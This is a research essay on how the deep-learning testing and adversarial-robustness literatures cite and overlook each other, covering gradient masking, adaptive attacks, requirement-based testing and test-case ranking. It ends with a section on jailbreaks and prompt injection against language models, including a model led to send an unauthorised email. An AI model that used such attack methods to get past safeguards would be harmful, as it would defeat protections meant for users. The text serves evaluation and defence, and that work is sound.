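Ian Goodfellow is the clearest link between the two literatures. He did early work on adversarial examples and later co-wrote TensorFuzz, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2019. Three of the four later testing papers in the sample cite TensorFuzz. These include both 2026 papers, neither of which cites Goodfellow's paper on the fast gradient sign method.

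Two early testing papers, one by Tian and colleagues and one by Ma and colleagues, cite Goodfellow and Papernot's 2017 essay on verification and testing. In nearly identical sentences, they cite it for the claim that measuring accuracy on randomly chosen test images can miss unusual failures. Tian and colleagues use this claim to argue for neuron coverage, whereas the essay suggested adversarial tests. The four later papers in the sample do not cite the essay.

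Two other robustness researchers, Xingjun Ma and Quanquan Gu, have written papers with testing researchers. Both worked on an adversarial training paper that Wang, Ma and colleagues presented at ICML in 2019. Gu later co-wrote Harel-Canada and colleagues' study of neuron coverage, and Ma co-wrote the RobOT paper. Yan and colleagues also cite the ICML paper.

RobOT took a measure directly from that paper. *RobOT* starts from the idea that an altered image is most useful for retraining if its loss is close to the highest that the perturbation set allows. To estimate how much higher the loss could still go, the team use the gradient g of the loss at the altered image x′. For a seed x and an ℓ∞ limit ε, the measure is

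c(x′) = ε · ‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The first term is the most the loss could rise between the seed and the edge of the set if the gradient stayed constant. The second is the part of that rise already reached at x′. A value of zero means that, to first order, no small step inside the set would raise the loss further.

For example, if the loss is the negative of the three-pixel classifier's score, then g = (−2, 1, −1). With ε = 0.2, the measure is 0.2 · 4 − 0 = 0.8 at the seed (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) and 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 at the worst image in the set, (0.4, 0.7, 0.2).

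Many testing tools limit the Euclidean distance instead, so the RobOT team derived a second version:

c(x′) = ε · ‖g‖₂

This version seems to contain a mistake. The perturbation set is centred on the seed, but the derivation measures the distance ε from the altered image, which makes the second term disappear. In the three-pixel example, the gradient has a Euclidean length of √6 everywhere, so the measure is 0.49 at both the seed and the worst image. Keeping the term (x′ − x) · g would bring the value at the worst image down to zero, as in the original. Without it, the measure ranks images by how steep the loss is, not by how close they are to the loss's peak. The explanation of why the Euclidean version should work depends on this derivation, but RobOT's reported gains in robustness don't, because they come from experiments.

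RobOT also measures success the way adversarial robustness research does. It criticizes testers for often claiming to have improved robustness when they have measured only ordinary accuracy, and it defines robustness as accuracy on adversarial examples made by a stated attack. For this definition it cites, among other works, the 2019 guidelines on evaluating robustness by Carlini and colleagues, which no other paper in the sample cites. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* mentions a white paper on good practice in evaluating adversarial robustness, probably the same document, and describes it as having a similar motivation.

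### Surveys and where they looked

The broadest of the surveys that cover both fields is *Secure Deep Learning Engineering*, from 2018. Its authors, who had backgrounds in artificial intelligence, software engineering and security, searched the main conferences of all three fields and then followed the references of the papers they found. They ended up with 223 papers:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
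| Security and privacy | 86 |
| Interpretability and understanding | 65 |
| Testing and verification | 53 |
| Datasets | 17 |

The survey argues that many security problems are closely tied to the poor quality control of deep-learning software, and that no single community can solve them. It collected papers by following references, so it could also have counted the citations between the security and testing groups, but it reports only how many papers each group contains.

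Later surveys show where testers publish. Of the 144 papers covered by *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), 38.2% appeared at software-engineering venues and 19.4% at artificial-intelligence venues, which its authors found surprisingly low. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* collected 68 papers from software engineering and 13 from machine learning, then restricted its detailed analysis to leading software-engineering venues. In the 2025 survey of coverage-guided testing by Guo and colleagues, more than two-thirds of the 89 papers come from software engineering. Two come from ICML, presumably including TensorFuzz, and only one comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations, which published much of the work on attacks and defences in the older reference lists.

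These figures partly reflect how the surveys searched for papers. Guo and colleagues read through four conferences and three journals in software engineering, found 44 papers, and used them to choose terms for a wider search. The terms include "testing", "coverage" and "fuzz", but not "adversarial", "attack" or "robustness". *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* searched for "machine learning" or "deep learning" combined with words such as "testing" and "fuzzing". Either search could easily miss a paper that looks for a network's failures but calls its method an attack. These terms suit a survey of testing, but a tester who uses them to find related work will mostly find papers by other testers.

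### Why might testers cite robustness papers less?

Peer review may also keep the fields apart, though this is conjecture. A reviewer at a software-engineering conference is likely to know the main testing tools and ask for a comparison with them, while a reviewer at a machine-learning conference is more likely to ask whether the authors tried PGD or AutoAttack. If so, authors who submit to software-engineering conferences have little reason to read far into the robustness literature, and their reviewers might not notice a missing reference for AutoAttack.

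How testers define their subject may also affect how much they cite robustness research. Duan and colleagues and Vekariya and colleagues both distinguish testing from attacks, and authors who make this distinction can leave out most robustness papers without seeming to ignore related work. The RobOT team could not, because they call adversarial examples bugs in the first lines of their paper.

One way to check these explanations would be to compare papers that the same testers have published at the two kinds of conference. If reviewers have more influence on citations, the machine-learning papers should cite more work on attacks, even on the same subject. If the testers' own view of their subject has more influence, their reference lists should be similar at both.

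## What did each community overlook?

Between 2017 and 2020, robustness researchers learned how easily claims to have made a network more robust can be wrong. Most testers did not apply this lesson, although a tester who retrains a network and reports that it now copes with fog is making much the same kind of claim as a researcher who proposes a defence against attacks. Robustness researchers paid little attention to ordinary software-engineering questions, such as what a system is supposed to do and how often it will fail in use.

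### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

By 2018, researchers who proposed a defence usually tested it with PGD or a similar attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that a defence could pass this test without being robust. The paper examined nine new defences from one machine-learning conference, all presented as resistant to an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker but leaves the network's errors in place. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

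Suppose the three-pixel classifier rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before it computes s = 2a − b + c − 0.5. A tiny change to a pixel then usually leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it starts. But the image (0.4, 0.7, 0.2), which differs from the seed (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) by 0.2 per pixel, still scores −0.2. An attacker can find it by computing the score with rounding and the gradient without it. The gradient is then (2, −1, 1), and PGD reaches the failing image by stepping against its signs.

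Athalye and colleagues used this trick against defences that process the image in ways that have no useful gradient. (It would also work for image changes that have no useful gradient.) Against defences that alter the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Their attacks kept within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, or about 8/255:

| Defence | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
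|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (cleans the image with a generative model) | 46% | 9% |

Plain adversarial training with PGD kept 47% accuracy under attack, so adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training had made the network less robust. The attack used to train the network with thermometer encoding was too weak to find its real errors. The same could happen to a tester who retrains a network on tests from a weak generator.

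Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of gradient masking. An evaluation is suspect if one large step works better than many small ones, if random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack misses, or if an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images. Another sign is hardness inversion, where a weaker attacker does better than a stronger one. This happened in the evaluation of thermometer encoding, where the developers' own gradient attack left accuracy at 80% but adversarial examples copied from another network reduced it to 67%.

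Carlini, Athalye and colleagues turned these lessons into guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The developers of a defence should state a threat model and then try as hard as they can to break the defence within it, using adaptive attacks, which are designed for that particular defence. Running well-known attacks with default settings is not enough, because other researchers chose those settings for older defences. The guidelines include a checklist that tells researchers not to use the fast gradient sign method, to try several different kinds of attack and to check that the attacks have converged. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through this checklist item by item. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey of defences, also warns against relying on the fast gradient sign method alone.

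Robustness researchers were also slow to learn this. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then picked thirteen recent defences and broke every one. Many developers had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without adjusting it to their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, which is also a reason for caution about fixed bundles such as AutoAttack.

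### Default attacks in a testing paper of 2026

Guo and colleagues list sets of adversarial examples among the usual materials for evaluating coverage measures. Testers generally make these sets with standard attacks. A recent example is Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, published in October 2026. Their method ranks unlabelled images so that people can label the likely errors first. To test the ranking on adversarial data, they ran four attacks from a software library with its default settings:

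| Attack | Year | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 2014 | One step, limit 8/255 |
| Basic iterative method (PGD without the random start) | 2016 | 10 steps, limit 8/255 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 2016 | 50 steps, fixed weight, confidence parameter 0 |
| PGD | 2017 | 10 steps, limit 8/255 |

Athalye and colleagues, by comparison, used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as each attack needed to converge. Liu and colleagues also left out the usual search for the best weight in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

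Liu and colleagues define robustness as how well their ranking works on adversarial images, and do not claim that any network is secure. Default attacks are a reasonable way to supply the errors they need, but an attacker could also try to defeat the ranking itself. The ranking favours images on which the network is uncertain, and Carlini and Wagner's attack tends to produce such images when its confidence parameter is zero. An adaptive attacker would look for errors that the network makes confidently, which the ranking would place far down the list. Athalye and colleagues had found this weakness in a detector of adversarial examples in 2018. High-confidence examples got past the detector even when the attack was not designed to evade it.

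Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, now often cite the guidelines even when robustness is a side issue. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a privacy paper, cites them to explain why it measures robustness with AutoAttack.

If testers had treated retraining as a defence, they would have had to state exactly what it protects against. For example, a tester might claim that a retrained network steers correctly in any fog up to a certain density. To check this, the tester would use the retrained network's own weights to search for the worst fog within that limit, instead of sampling another batch of foggy images. Testers would also have trusted low bug counts less, because DeepXplore and DLFuzz follow gradients, and a network with masked gradients could pass their tests with few failures and still be full of errors. Random search with the same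 budget would be an easy way to check for this.

### Requirements in the terms of the task

Checking that a network's answer stays the same does not establish what the correct answer is, so a driving network that always accelerates passes every such test.

Software engineers normally start from requirements. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to neural networks with rules of the form "if the input has these features, then the network shall do this". One of its driving rules is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, the network shall not accelerate. This rule comes from a section of the Virginia traffic code that forbids following too closely.

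The rule is deliberately easier to satisfy than the law. It applies only at very short distances, and it forbids accelerating but doesn't require braking, so breaking the rule should also mean breaking the law. But this holds only at higher speeds. At 18 km/h, a two-second gap is 10 metres, so in slower traffic a car can be closer than 10 metres and still keep a two-second gap.

The method has three steps:

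1. Label the training images with the features that the rules mention, such as "in the same lane". For driving scenes, a program derives these labels from a map of the objects in the image and their positions.
2. Take an image generator that responds to text, and train it further on the images that match the "if" part of a rule.
3. Generate new images from that text, run the network on them and check its output against the "then" part.

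The rule thus supplies both the test images and the oracle. Mozumder and colleagues wrote 23 rules for four datasets. For ImageNet, one rule says that a single real animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs must get one of the 59 bird labels. Three accurate networks satisfied the four ImageNet rules on 93.7% to 99.5% of the generated images. The remaining failures are serious, since confusing two species of bird does not count as a failure.

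On the other three datasets, the tests found failures for 17 of 19 rules. Mozumder and colleagues put the rate of false alarms below 11.5%, but they calculate it as a share of all tests, not of the reported failures. The two rates differ widely for the rule that the network must accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres. About 11% of the tests for this rule failed. The researchers inspected 30 of these failures, and all were false alarms because every image showed a vehicle within 10 metres. After they corrected the generator's training data, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that image was invalid too.

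A failure can also reveal a badly written rule. The network very often broke the rule that it must slow down if a red or yellow light controls its lane. In the failures the researchers inspected, the light was red but far down the road. A developer might add "within 25 metres" to the rule instead of changing the network.

Most neural-network testers had overlooked requirements too. Mozumder and colleagues say that the testing literature has mainly checked whether answers stay the same, and 12 of their own 23 rules, such as "a very thick 3 is still a 3", check this too. Chen and colleagues' tool, Detect, also defines the behavior it expects in terms of the task.

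Robustness researchers could have used such rules to define perturbation sets that matter to a driver. The two approaches also combine well: RBT4DNN samples its images at random, but an attacker could instead search the generator's latent codes for the image that makes the network accelerate most. Someone would then have to check that the image still matches the rule, because the search might exploit the generator's mistakes as well as the network's.

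### Which inputs are worth labelling?

Labels are expensive. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, point out that labelling ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers about nine years. A company with a million new photographs and money to label 500 of them wants those 500 to include as many errors as possible. DeepGini ranks the photographs by

G(x) = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to label i. With two labels, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.5, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18. The tester labels the images with the highest scores first.

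Feng and colleagues explain why ranking test images by neuron coverage works badly. One common measure counts how many neurons have ever been among the k most active in their layer. Taken alone, every image covers k neurons per layer, so all images get the same score. A tester can instead choose images that cover new neurons, but about 1% of a test set is enough to reach maximum coverage, and the measure can't rank the rest.

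DeepGini misses errors that the network makes confidently. Liu and colleagues try to catch these with 30 saved copies of the network from different stages of its training. An image ranks high if the copies disagree with the final network about it, or if the final network's two most probable labels are close. These are some of their results for one CIFAR-10 network, where a perfect ranking scores 1:

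| Ranking | Unaltered images, first 500 | Adversarial images, first 500 | Adversarial images, whole ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.063 | 0.686 | 0.748 |
| DeepGini | 0.541 | 0.942 | 0.836 |
| Method of Liu and colleagues | 0.563 | 0.944 | 0.926 |

The adversarial images are a poor test of the first 500 places in the ranking, because most of the images cause errors and even a random order does well. Over the whole ranking, the newer method does clearly better, probably because the saved copies help with confident errors.

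Robustness researchers lost little by ignoring test selection as long as they studied small pixel changes, because their seed images already had labels and the changes didn't alter those labels. Test selection would have been more useful for attacks without a distance limit, where a person has to check each result. Machine learning researchers had long used uncertainty scores similar to those in test selection to choose which training examples to label.

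### Failure in use and in the whole system

Reliability engineers want to know how often a system will fail under the conditions they expect. Carlini and colleagues explain why random tests may not be enough to find out. If a system fails once in a billion runs, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. To be 95% sure that the failure rate is below one in a billion, a tester would need about three billion random tests without a failure.

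Whether such a rare failure matters depends on how much the system is used. A thousand cars that each process 30 images a second for ten hours a day would process about a billion images daily, so a failure that occurs once in a billion images would happen about once a day. Neither an attack success rate nor a typical bug count measures how often failures occur in use.

A wrong output also does not always cause an accident. Suppose that a car's camera takes five images of each stop sign, that the network misses the sign in 10% of images, and that the car drives on only if the network misses the sign in all five. If the misses are independent, the car ignores one sign in 100,000. If the misses all fall on the same tenth of signs, such as those half hidden by trees, it ignores one in ten. An attacker who puts a sticker on a sign also affects all five images. Error rates on separate images do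 not distinguish these cases.

Some security researchers did raise this point. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) calls for applying established practices from systems security to machine learning. *Ares* (2022) blames the usual threat model for practitioners' lack of interest in attacks, and quotes one organisation's remark that the subject "looks futuristic". It proposes a simulation in which an attacker and a defender respond to each other. Neural-network testers have not always looked at the whole system either. DeepTest, for example, measured errors in steering angles but did not simulate whether the car would crash.

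### How the two sides reply

Robustness researchers answer that they chose small pixel changes as a simplified problem and never thought them realistic. Carlini and colleagues call this threat model "highly limited", but value it because anyone can check a claim about it. They add that a network that fails under small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. This argument is good if the real attacker can also alter pixels, but weaker for a camera in bad weather, because fog does not produce the patterns that PGD finds.

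Carlini and colleagues wrote their guidelines for three purposes: stopping an attacker, measuring the worst case in an unpredictable environment, and comparing machines with people. They say that adaptive evaluation is necessary for all three. The guidelines are therefore relevant to testers, even though testers answer that security rules do not apply to them because they study weather, blur and sensor noise, not attackers. A tester can report 95% accuracy on a representative sample of foggy images without an adversary, but should look for the worst fog before claiming that a network is robust to fog, because that claim covers the worst case too.

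### Does the same division exist for language models?

CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, brought behavioural testing from software engineering to language models. Its users write three kinds of test. The first checks that a model handles simple cases of a skill, such as negation. The second checks that its answer stays the same after an irrelevant change, such as a different name in a restaurant review. The third checks that a change doesn't move the answer in the wrong direction. For example, adding a complaint to a review should not make the model rate it as more positive. Users base these tests on what the task requires and don't search for the worst case.

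Attack research on language models has concentrated on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who include the adversarial robustness researchers Carlini and Tramèr, criticise this work. Their paper first appeared as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, and its 2026 conference version has the blunter title *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

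Rando and colleagues admit that even the problem of small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade. Language models make each part of the problem harder. Nobody has a formal definition of "harmful", so researchers often ask another language model to judge the outputs, and many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. The input has no natural limit. Gradients help less because text consists of separate symbols, and people were still finding stronger attacks than automatic methods could. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers can't repeat the experiments.

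The old division therefore recurs in a weaker form. Jailbreak research starts from the rule that a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the input, and a software engineer would call that rule a requirement. Some research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, also examines the whole system, for example by checking whether the model sent an unauthorised email.

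The gap between average and worst-case performance remains. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that worst-case security has barely improved. They ask researchers to state whether a paper addresses a real security problem or aims at scientific understanding, and to use narrow, formal problems when the aim is understanding.

Test selection could help with the shortage of human judges by choosing which outputs people should check. Liu and colleagues tried their ranking on two small language models, GPT-2 and OPT-125m, with mixed results. They counted an output as a failure if it shared too few words and word pairs with a reference text. This measure doesn't show whether an answer is harmful.
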